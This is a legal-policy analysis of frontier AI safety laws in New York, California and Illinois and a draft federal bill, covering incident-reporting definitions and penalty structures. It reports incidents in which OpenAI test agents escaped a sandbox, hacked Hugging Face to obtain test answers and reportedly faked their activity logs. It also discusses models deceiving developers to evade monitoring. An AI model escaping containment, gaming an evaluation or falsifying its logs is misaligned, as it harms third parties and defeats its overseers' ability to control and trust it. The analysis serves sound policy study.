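Two days before the legislature passed RAISE, the AI Alliance (2025), an association of open-source developers, academics and nonprofits, wrote to legislative leaders to oppose the bill. It said the protocol would bring "layers of busy work" without clear standards for satisfactory procedures and mitigations. Frazier made a similar complaint about the terms "appropriate", "unreasonable" and "safety protocol". His complaint was stronger for the first two, because the bill does define "safety protocol".

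The letter's more specific objection concerned open models. Developers of these models cannot monitor or stop people who run downloaded copies, so the Alliance argued that they could not feasibly meet a duty to anticipate and mitigate malicious use. It predicted a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York, which would deprive startups of free models they build on.

The bill's cybersecurity part covered only models "within the large developer's control", so an open developer did not have to secure copies held by others. The testing part had no such limit, but an open developer could have complied by fine-tuning its own model to remove its refusals and then testing the result. Safeguards are the main difficulty, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can add filters and close accounts, while an open developer can rely only on protections that survive modification,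 such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

If a model could seriously help someone build a weapon once its refusals were removed, the ban would probably have stopped an open release while allowing a closed one. The Alliance was right that the bill restricted open models more than closed ones, though "de facto ban" accurately describes its effect only on open models with dangerous abilities. Supporters of the bill would probably say developers should withhold these models.

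The Alliance also said that the bill would make developers liable for other people's misuse, and that it rested on "untested concepts" such as whether a developer could reasonably foresee a harmful use. Foreseeability is one of the oldest ideas in negligence law, but courts have had few chances to apply it to open models. The B print counted harm caused by a third party against the developer only if the harm was foreseeable, the developer could reasonably have prevented it, and the developer's own activities had contributed substantially to it. It also left a developer free to argue that someone else was responsible.

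*For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) gave the fullest reply to the complaint about vagueness. Salib wrote that all laws contain some vague terms, so an objection to vagueness as such would count against any law. Flexible standards have an advantage when nobody yet knows the best precautions, and both SB 1047 and RAISE let companies choose among thousands of possible precautions. Salib conceded that a better definition of "unreasonable" might exist.

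OpenAI's testing history supports the point about flexibility, since a statute that listed the hacking tests the company used in April 2025 would have been out of date within months. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of OpenAI's coding models, describes the changes. OpenAI introduced a test in April 2025 in which models attack a simulated network, reworked its set of hacking puzzles in July, and added new network scenarios in August, November and the following February.

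Courts are less prepared to apply reasonableness to frontier AI developers than to drivers and doctors. They have decided thousands of cases about drivers and doctors, and a witness can describe what a competent doctor normally does. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a suit by an attorney general may well settle before a judge rules. For some years, a developer's best guide to "reasonable" would have been whatever its competitors were doing. RAISE partly reflected this by requiring developers to take account of "industry best practices" in their yearly review. That requirement is some help, but it lets the regulated companies set much of the standard.

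Salib also argued that critics should accept RAISE because they had little reason to expect a better law from Congress. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but California enacted SB 53 a little over three months after Salib's argument, and it contains neither the ban nor the duty to prevent unreasonable risk.

### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

Under SB 53, as Gluck summarises it, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures it takes when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from models it uses only internally. Gluck regards this list as more prescriptive than New York's 2025 definition and thinks the shorter New York list would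 have left firms less certain about how to comply.

A compliance officer can confirm that the framework has something under each of the ten headings on California's list. The developer largely decides what to write there. For example, it has to describe its thresholds, but the statute does not say how dangerous a model must be to cross one.

The statute in effect makes a company's own promises enforceable. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how California should carry out the law, explains that the law trusts companies to design their own practices, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives government the means to verify what they say. New York's 2026 amendment and the Illinois law adopted the same approach, and the amendment dropped the deployment ban. A court would ultimately have decided which safeguards were appropriate under RAISE as first passed, but under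 the current laws the company decides, and a court mainly determines whether the company did what it wrote.

This should help a developer that wants certainty, since it can write its commitments as precisely as it likes, but precise commitments are also easier to break. Suppose one company promises that five outside biologists will test each new model for two weeks, and another promises "appropriate expert testing". If only four biologists are available, the first company has broken its framework and may owe a penalty. The second company could hire one biologist for an afternoon and still argue that it had complied. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague commitments, which create less legal risk.

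Some factors favour more detailed frameworks. Anyone can read a published framework and criticise an empty one. Ziosi also lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it begins to implement the law. A company can change a commitment that no longer suits it, but if the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The well-funded laboratory in the earlier example would have faced the deployment ban under New York's 2025 bill, but at its current revenue, the enacted laws do not even require it to have a framework.

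### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a dispute arose about the wording of a framework. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous abilities. The company had no definitive evidence that the model belonged at that level but could not rule it out.

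Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the release broke California law. The group said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for any model at the High level, in case it deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, and OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

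OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown in testing. OpenAI had already written in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High cyber rating was enough by itself to require the safeguards. It promised to make the framework's intended meaning more explicit in later versions.

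The dispute was almost entirely about that wording rather than the facts. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but it wrote in the system card that this monitoring happened after the fact and would not have been an adequate safeguard against the risks of internal deployment. So if the framework did require misalignment safeguards, OpenAI's own account suggests that the company did not meet the requirement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said that they did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

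OpenAI's reading did not settle the matter either, because "long-range autonomy" was unclear. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test or fixed threshold for it, and relied on substitute measures and its own experts' judgment. The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI described its network-attack results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours of work, but the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one outside firm's benchmark. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

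Critics found the same difficulties in RAISE, but here OpenAI wrote the words. A company can reasonably object to a fine for misreading a legislature's vague phrase, but it has less ground to object when it wrote the phrase itself and could have corrected it at any time. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but whether they would read a safety framework the same way is unsettled. If they accept the company's stated intention, a firm could write loosely and explain later what it meant, whereas relying on the natural reading would force firms to draft with more care. The A print's abandoned requirement that an outsider be able to tell whether the developer had followed its protocol was aimed at this problem, and Gluck's summary of SB 53 contains nothing like it.

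Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little. He said a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it, changing it when necessary. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or ruling over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed.

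The argument returned in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Johnston said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*. Critics also thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt further development. The wording of that threshold, which refers to finding unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", was also open to dispute. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the attack but accepted that it was unclear whether the flaws in this case were serious enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating but promised a technical report.

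Nolan's July article calls the framework a voluntary commitment, while the February one calls the same commitments legally binding. Both are partly right, because OpenAI chose the framework's content freely but California law now requires the company to follow it.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what the Midas Project alleged in February. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations.

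The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, but not SB 53. The attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The unfair competition law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and "unfair" is no easier to measure than "unreasonable". Although SB 53 leaves out the vaguest duties, OpenAI still faces equally vague ones under older laws.

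## What must be reported: the definitions of harm and safety incident

Clark's most specific complaint about RAISE was that he expected the term "safety incident" to produce many needless reports. Under the 2025 bill, unless "critical harm" had actually occurred, an event was a safety incident only if it showed that such harm had become more likely. Any change to the definition of critical harm therefore also changed what a developer had to report.

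The laws that California, New York and Illinois later enacted keep this structure under new names. They define harm somewhat more broadly but require reports in far fewer situations. When OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, California officials concluded that the state's law had not required a report.

### Critical harm and catastrophic risk

The table compares the harm definition in the B print of RAISE, as AGORA reproduces it, with the definition in the enacted laws. Gluck describes the enacted definition as identical in California and New York.

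| | Critical harm (RAISE, B print) | Catastrophic risk (enacted laws) |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion, not counting falls in share value |
| How the harm comes about | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime requiring at least recklessness or gross negligence | Expert-level help with such a weapon; a crime or cyberattack by a model with no meaningful human intervention; or a model evading its developer's or user's control |
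| Link to the developer | The developer's use, storage or release of the model "caused or materially enabled" the harm | The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of it will "materially contribute" to the harm |
| Number of events | Not specified | The harm must arise from a single incident |

The causal words probably matter more than the casualty figures. Suppose a group spends a year building a weapon and a model saves it one month. The model has contributed to the attack, but a developer could argue that the model did not enable it, because the group would have succeeded anyway.

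RAISE also had a separate causation test for cases where a person, such as a terrorist, inflicted the harm. The A print, published by the New York State Senate, required only that the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The B print replaced this with the stricter three-part test described earlier, and counted the person's conduct as foreseeable only if it was a "probable consequence" of those activities. Read literally, "probable" would exclude most misuse. A developer with 100 million users might foresee a one-in-a-thousand chance that one of them will attempt mass murder, but the attempt would not be probable. The enacted laws dropped this test, which is one reason Gluck calls their standard broad.

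The B print also narrowed the part about autonomous models, from those acting with "limited" human intervention to those acting with "no meaningful" intervention. If an agent works for a week while an engineer skims a daily summary and clicks "approve", the intervention is limited but arguably still meaningful. Its developer could have argued that the agent fell outside the B print's wording, but not the A print's. The enacted laws kept the narrower wording but added evasion of control as a separate way a model can cause harm.

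They also added exclusions for risks that come from information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, or from lawful activity of the federal government.

### Four kinds of event and one condition

The B print listed a known case of critical harm as a safety incident, which the A print had oddly left out. Both prints also listed four kinds of event:

- autonomous behavior by a frontier model that no user requested
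- theft, malicious use, accidental release, unauthorized access or escape of a model's weights
- the critical failure of a technical or administrative control
- unauthorized use of a frontier model

On its own, this list would have covered far too many events. If a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a day and do something unrequested in one out of every 10,000, that is 1,000 events a day. A teenager who lies about their age to open an account is arguably an unauthorized user. Whether an event met the definition therefore depended almost entirely on a further condition, that it occur in a way that "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

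This condition filters out many ordinary events. Suppose a customer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent also deletes a folder of old test data. The developer would not have had to report the deletion, even though nobody requested it, because agents often make such mistakes and one more is no evidence that a mass-casualty attack or a billion-dollar crime has become more likely.

Suppose that a software update switches off the filter that blocks questions about weapons, and engineers restore it three hours later. A control has failed, perhaps critically. If the logs contain no dangerous questions from that period, the risk rose while the filter was off and then fell back. The bill did not specify whether the risk still had to be higher when the report was due. Most lawyers would probably have advised the company to report the incident.

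In the third case, a researcher posts a prompt that gets around a model's refusals on biology questions. People eventually find such prompts for most models, and the developer had assumed that someone would. The risk is higher than it was the day before, but no higher than the developer had already estimated. The bill gave no baseline for "increased", so the developer could reasonably conclude either that the risk had increased or that it had not.

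RAISE would not have required companies to report routine mistakes, so Clark's prediction overstates the problem if he had those in mind. He was right that a company would regularly face doubtful cases. It would probably have reported many of them, because the maximum fine for a first violation was $10 million and there was no penalty for an unnecessary report. Five doubtful reports a week, at ten hours of staff time each, would have occupied slightly more than one full-time employee. That is a small cost for a company that has spent over $100 million on training. His point about distraction is stronger in a real emergency, when the people who understand the problem would have to fix it and explain it to the state at the same time.

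Bores had replied that the deadline matched the one for cyber incidents in financial services and that the first report could be short. The text supports his claim about length, since a report needed only the date, the reasons the event qualified and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

The comparison with finance works better for the reporting deadline than for the definition of an incident. New York's cybersecurity regulation gives banks and insurers 72 hours from when they determine that a reportable incident has occurred, such as a ransomware infection in a material part of their systems or an intrusion likely to do material harm to their normal operations. Under RAISE, the 72 hours could start earlier, when the developer learned enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. A bank can usually tell whether its payment system is down, whereas a developer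 under RAISE had to judge a change in the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

The requirement to give reasons could also have discouraged reports. A company would have had to tell the attorney general in writing that its model had shown an increased risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and the bill did not guarantee that the statement would stay confidential. Some lawyers would have advised against writing it unless the case was clear. The same vague phrase could have caused both overreporting by cautious companies and underreporting by defensive ones.

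### Critical safety incidents in the enacted laws

The three enacted laws use the term "critical safety incident" and define it identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. A developer must report:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or modification or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
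- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

Only the deception category applies before anyone has suffered harm. If thieves copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft under these laws until it led to an injury.

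Sources disagree somewhat about what the loss-of-control category covers. Gluck's chart lists "loss of property" alongside death and bodily injury, which would make the category much wider. Arnold and Llerena say that every category except deception requires actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also describes the law as limited to death, injury and catastrophe. This narrower reading fits better with how California officials have since applied the statute.

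Developers would not have to report any of the three ordinary events under these laws. The deleted folder, the broken filter and the published prompt injured nobody, and no model deceived its developer in any of them. The new definition therefore resolves most of the complaint about over-reporting.

Arnold and Llerena think that limiting reports to deaths and huge losses goes too far, because the state would learn little that it would not have heard anyway. They also object to making a report depend on whether a model deceived anyone or whether catastrophic risk has risen, because investigators often cannot answer those questions until they have the information that the report is supposed to provide. In their view, legislatures can cover more kinds of incident when each report is so short.

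The reports are still short. California's statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, requires the three items from RAISE plus a note on whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York's law requires the same four items. The deadlines differ in both length and starting point. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover the incident, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to form a reasonable belief that it has.

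Every three months, large frontier developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The state could learn of some near misses this way, but only if the company has assessed them as catastrophic risks.

### Looser wording in Congress

The July 22 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same four categories but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them. Any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights would be reportable, as would any "loss of control of such model". Reports would be due within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

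This would close the gap for stolen weights, but the draft does not define loss of control. The coding agent that deleted a folder was, in a sense, briefly out of its user's control. Under RAISE, the developer could have argued that the deletion was not evidence of increased risk. The FRONTIER Act does not require such evidence for loss of control, so Clark's complaint would apply more strongly to it than to the bill he was criticising. A court or regulator would presumably read the phrase to mean something more serious than a deleted folder, but a compliance officer with a three-day deadline could not be sure.

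A second federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give companies seven days to notify the Commerce Department of an incident. It covers a model's attempts to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion into Hugging Face is a real case for testing these definitions. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and it had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Nobody had told the models to leave the test environment, and no one is known to have been physically injured.

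| Text | Status in July 2026 | Most relevant wording | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE, B print | Replaced in March 2026 | Unrequested autonomous behavior or a critical control failure, with evidence of increased risk | Very probably, within 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | In force | Deception of the developer, with "materially increased" catastrophic risk | Unclear; state officials said no |
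| New York's amended law and Illinois SB 315 | Not yet in effect | Same as California | Same doubt, with a 72-hour deadline |
| FRONTIER Act draft | Not enacted | "Loss of control" | Yes, within 72 hours |

The 2025 text fits the event well, because the agents did something nobody had requested and the controls around them failed. A real break-in by agents that were supposed to be confined is much stronger evidence of risk than a deleted folder, because critical harm included crimes committed by a model without meaningful human intervention. A lawyer for the company could still have argued that stealing test answers falls far short of causing $1 billion in damage.

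Under SB 53, only the deception category could apply, and Arnold and Llerena found each part of it uncertain. They wrote in July, when nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an investigation in late August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding makes it considerably easier to argue that the deception category applies.

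The law excludes deceptive behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, so Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably fell outside the exclusion. That seems a better reading than KQED's broader report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The hardest question is whether the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that it did, because the monetary harm was limited and the link to a future mass-casualty event was remote. One could reply that the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks by autonomous models and models that evade control, and that this incident involved both on a small scale. But the models had the same abilities the day before the attack, so the attack may have revealed a risk without increasing it. RAISE had the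 same problem of a missing baseline.

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow of that office told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR had not yet published its findings about the logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

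Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is defending his own vetoed bill, but its list of reportable incidents closely resembled the one in RAISE, so he is probably right.

A broader definition would not have guaranteed a prompt report. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The deadlines in all these texts start when the developer discovers or learns something, so a company that monitors its tests badly gets more time.

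### Why California sued under older laws

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI does not appear to rest on SB 53. Neither the first page nor the introduction of the Attorney General's complaint mentions the law, and news reports describe only unfair competition and public nuisance claims. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, refers to unfair and unlawful business practices. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, explains the nuisance claim that OpenAI's conduct puts critical infrastructure and the public at risk.

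The attorney general could still use SB 53 indirectly. California courts allow the state to treat a violation of another statute as an "unlawful" business practice, so the attorney general could argue that OpenAI violated the unfair competition law by violating SB 53. But basing that argument on a failure to report would be awkward, because the state's own emergency office said the attack was not reportable.

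The remedies may also have influenced the choice. Boone reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Gluck's chart lists court orders to change a company's conduct among New York's remedies, but only a civil penalty for California. So even a clear violation of SB 53 would not have given Bonta most of what he is asking for.

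OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. It had already called for a stronger SB 53 in August. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company as saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards".

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The FRONTIER Act's wording would probably have required a report on each episode, which bears on the argument about over-reporting. Eighty short reports would be a minor burden for a company of OpenAI's size, but the count depends on what OpenAI and the state meant by "losing control", and a looser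 reading could make it much larger.

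## How the penalty clauses work and how the fines fall by size of firm

Even if the Hugging Face attack had been reportable under SB 53, a court could have fined OpenAI at most $1 million for failing to report it. The penalty clause in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) sets that limit. The clauses in New York and Illinois closely resemble it, and none of the three lets the state fine a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue. The RAISE bill that Clark criticised was much harsher on such companies because it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, whatever the developer's revenue.

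### Which breaches lead to a fine

SB 53's penalty clause lists four breaches: failing to publish or send a "compliant document", making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* adds a fifth, failing to have the annual independent audit.

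The word "compliant" makes the first breach much broader, because a company can publish a document on time and still break the law by leaving something out. For example, the report that goes with a new model has to list the languages the model supports. A large developer that forgot the list could be fined, even though anyone could check whether the model supports a language by trying it.

The A print of the 2025 RAISE bill, from the New York State Senate, allowed a penalty for any violation of the section containing the developer's main duties, from keeping test records to obeying the deployment ban. It set a separate penalty for retaliation against whistleblowers of up to $10,000 per employee, paid to the employee.

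SB 1047 was stricter than the other bills in most respects but more lenient about paperwork. Under the final text from the California Legislature, a developer would have owed a civil penalty for breaching its safety duties only if the breach caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A missing document that harmed nobody would usually have led to no penalty, though the attorney general could still have asked for a court order.

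### Duties without fines for smaller developers

Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties, but all three penalty clauses apply only to a "large frontier developer". If a company with $400 million in revenue concealed a loss of control that had killed someone, it would breach the reporting duty in every state but owe no penalty under these clauses. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) also describes California's penalty as one for large frontier developers.

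Smaller developers could still face action under other laws. A breach of SB 53 might also violate California's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. New York's act preserves remedies under existing law. These risks are real but much less direct than fines written into the acts themselves.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers below the compute or revenue threshold to monitor their growth, since they could face substantial fines if they cross it and fail to comply. The advice is sensible for a company that already trains frontier models and is approaching $500 million in revenue. A company that crosses only the compute threshold takes on new duties but is not liable for these fines.

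New York and Illinois also have a smaller, daily penalty. Large frontier developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts, and the state agency can charge $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information. The agency must hold a hearing first but does not have to go to court. A full year's delay would cost $365,000. The New York provision is carelessly worded, since it applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. Smaller companies are probably safe, because only large frontier developers have to file.

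### How to count violations

The three laws set a maximum penalty per violation without defining a violation. Suppose a large developer commits in its framework to outside testing before every release, then releases six models in a year without any. The state could treat this as one violation or six.

In New York and Illinois, the maximum fine rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for each "subsequent" one. A subsequent violation might be any violation after the first, or only one that the company commits after a court has penalised it. The table gives the maximum fines for the six releases under each reading, once the Illinois framework duty takes effect in 2028.

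| How a court counts the six releases | California | New York | Illinois | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Six first violations, since no court has yet ruled | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million | $18 million |
| One first violation and five subsequent ones | $6 million | $16 million | $16 million | $38 million |

The states enforce their laws separately, so one lapse can lead to three fines, though not always, because the duties differ slightly. A company that reports an incident five days after discovering it has met California's 15-day deadline but has probably missed the 72-hour deadline in the other two states.

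A court would probably not count each day as a new violation. New York and Illinois legislators wrote a daily penalty for disclosure statements, which suggests that they did not intend one elsewhere. If a court did count each day, a framework missing for 100 days could cost a company $298 million in New York alone. SB 1047 capped fines for "related violations" at $10 million, but only for auditors and operators of large computing clusters, whose individual fines were at most $50,000 or $100,000. The enacted laws do not cap anyone's total fines.

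Fortune (2026), covering the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, reported that penalties under SB 53 could reach millions of dollars, depending on the severity and duration of the breach. The bill's penalty clause mentions severity but not duration, and the total could exceed $1 million only if a court found more than one violation.

### Severity, knowledge and who can sue

All three enacted laws tie the amount of the penalty to the severity of the violation, unlike the A print of RAISE. None of the three requires the court to consider the developer's size or ability to pay.

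The penalty clauses do not generally require the state to prove that a developer knew it was breaking the law. False statements are a partial exception, since the enacted laws excuse those that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that fails to report an incident because it misread the definition has no equivalent excuse, although a court could treat an honest mistake as less severe.

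Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, and Illinois pays the money into a fund connected with the attorney general's office. The 2025 RAISE bill also let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to change its conduct, but New York's amended clause provides only for a penalty. Gluck's chart lists such orders among the state's remedies, so it fits the earlier text better.

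None of the penalty clauses includes a right to cure. Three trade groups asked California for a cure period of at least 60 days, but the legislature did not add one.

### From percentages to fixed amounts

RAISE's penalties changed in both form and size. The bill as introduced set fines of up to 5 percent of a model's training cost, rising to 15 percent for repeat offenders, MeriTalk reported. AEI put this at $5 million to $15 million, which is correct for a training run that cost $100 million but too low for a more expensive one. SB 1047 also based fines on training cost, but it used higher percentages and calculated the cost from the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices.

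| Text | Maximum for a first violation, then for later ones | On a $100 million training run | On a $1 billion training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 10%, then 30% of compute cost | $10 million, then $30 million | $100 million, then $300 million |
| RAISE as introduced | 5%, then 15% of training cost | $5 million, then $15 million | $50 million, then $150 million |
| RAISE as passed in 2025 | $10 million, then $30 million | The same | The same |
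| SB 53 before September 2025 | $10 million | The same | The same |
| SB 53 as enacted | $1 million per violation | The same | The same |
| RAISE as amended in 2026, and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | The same | The same |

When New York legislators replaced the percentages with a flat cap, they doubled the maximum first fine for a developer with a $100 million training run and cut it by four-fifths for one with a $1 billion run. The two methods give the same maximum at $200 million, so developers whose runs cost less than that faced a higher maximum after the change. New York's new caps apply to every developer and match what California's SB 1047 would have allowed for a $100 million run, roughly the cheapest that bill covered.

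The percentage version had drawn criticism from the industry. MeriTalk quotes Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, who said the bill as introduced would "effectively crown the existing tech giants" while small developers got tied up in red tape. She objected to the cost of complying, which a different kind of fine would not have addressed.

SB 1047 was also unclear about which training costs counted toward the penalty when a smaller firm became a developer by fine-tuning another company's model. If the firm spent $30 million fine-tuning a model that had cost $500 million to train, 10 percent of the cost of "the computing power used to train the covered model" could mean $3 million, or $53 million if the original training counts.

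The September 2025 amendments to California's SB 53 raised the revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote. New York made the same cut for first violations in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that New York still allows higher fines than California because only New York raises the maximum for repeat violations.

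### Fines as a share of revenue

The next table compares the maximum penalty for one violation with a company's annual revenue. It assumes that each company has trained a frontier model and spent slightly more than $100 million on such models, enough for the 2025 bill to cover it.

| Annual revenue | 2025 RAISE, first violation ($10 million) | 2025 RAISE, repeat ($30 million) | Enacted laws, first violation ($1 million) | New York and Illinois, repeat ($3 million) |
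|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 60% | No fine | No fine |
| Just over $500 million | 2% | 6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.002% | 0.006% |

A flat cap on fines is always a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Under the enacted laws, a developer just over the revenue threshold still risks about a hundred times the share that a company with $50 billion in revenue does. But the threshold limits that share, so no company that the states can fine risks more than 0.2 percent of its previous year's revenue for a first violation in any one state. California's September amendments raised the threshold and lowered the maximum fine, which together reduced the largest possible share more than either change would have alone. A company just above the old $100 million threshold risked 10 percent of its revenue under the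 old maximum, about fifty times the share that a company just above the new threshold risks now.

The percentage-based fines in the original RAISE bill would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The company with $50 million in revenue would have risked a fine of $5 million on a $100 million training run, or 10 percent of its revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue and a $1 billion run would have risked $50 million, or 0.1 percent. The smaller company's share would have been a hundred times the larger one's, compared with a thousand times under the $10 million cap.

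These figures overstate the danger to a young company with plenty of cash. The laboratory in the earlier example has $40 million in revenue and $2 billion from investors, so a $10 million fine would take a quarter of its revenue but only 0.5 percent of the money it has raised. Bores had a reasonable case if most companies covered by RAISE were in that position. But the 2025 bill treated that laboratory the same as a company with only $20 million left after paying for its training run, which would be in much more trouble. A maximum first fine would take half of the second company's cash, and the maximum for a repeat violation would be more than it had.

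Comparing a fine with revenue can also understate its effect on an established company. If the wholesaler mentioned earlier, with $600 million in sales and $12 million in profit, had trained a frontier model, it would lose a twelfth of its annual profit to a $1 million fine.

The ceiling of 0.2 percent also depends on how a court counts violations. In the example of the six untested releases, the highest total was $38 million, or 7.6 percent of revenue for a company just over the threshold. A definition of "violation" would therefore do more to protect the smallest companies that the states can fine than the largest.

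New York and Illinois also charge large frontier developers a fee, which they owe even if they never break the law. The fee is a "pro rata" share of the cost of administering the law, but New York's act does not define how to calculate the shares. If eight companies split $4 million a year equally, each would pay $500,000. That is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.001 percent for one with $50 billion.

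### Large fines for minor violations

Clark was right that the 2025 bill permitted multi-million-dollar fines for minor, technical violations. A developer that published its safety protocol but forgot to send the state a copy could be fined up to $10 million, because the bill set no lower maximum for paperwork violations.

Bores had replied that courts typically keep the maximum for severe violations. The wording allowed this, since a fine "not exceeding" $10 million could be $5,000. American judges who set civil penalties commonly consider the harm done, the defendant's good faith and any earlier violations, and a forgotten copy would look trivial on all three. Even a $2 million fine for a first violation would have been a fifth of the maximum. A repeat violation was more worrying, because $2 million was only a fifteenth of the $30 million maximum and a judge might well be less lenient.

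Bores's argument relies on judges, but many companies would settle before a judge set a penalty, and the maximum would affect how much they were willing to pay to avoid a trial. A critique of RAISE in Lawfare also questioned whether judges had the capacity to handle such disputes predictably. Salib answered, also in Lawfare, that every regulator has limited resources and some discretion over which cases to bring.

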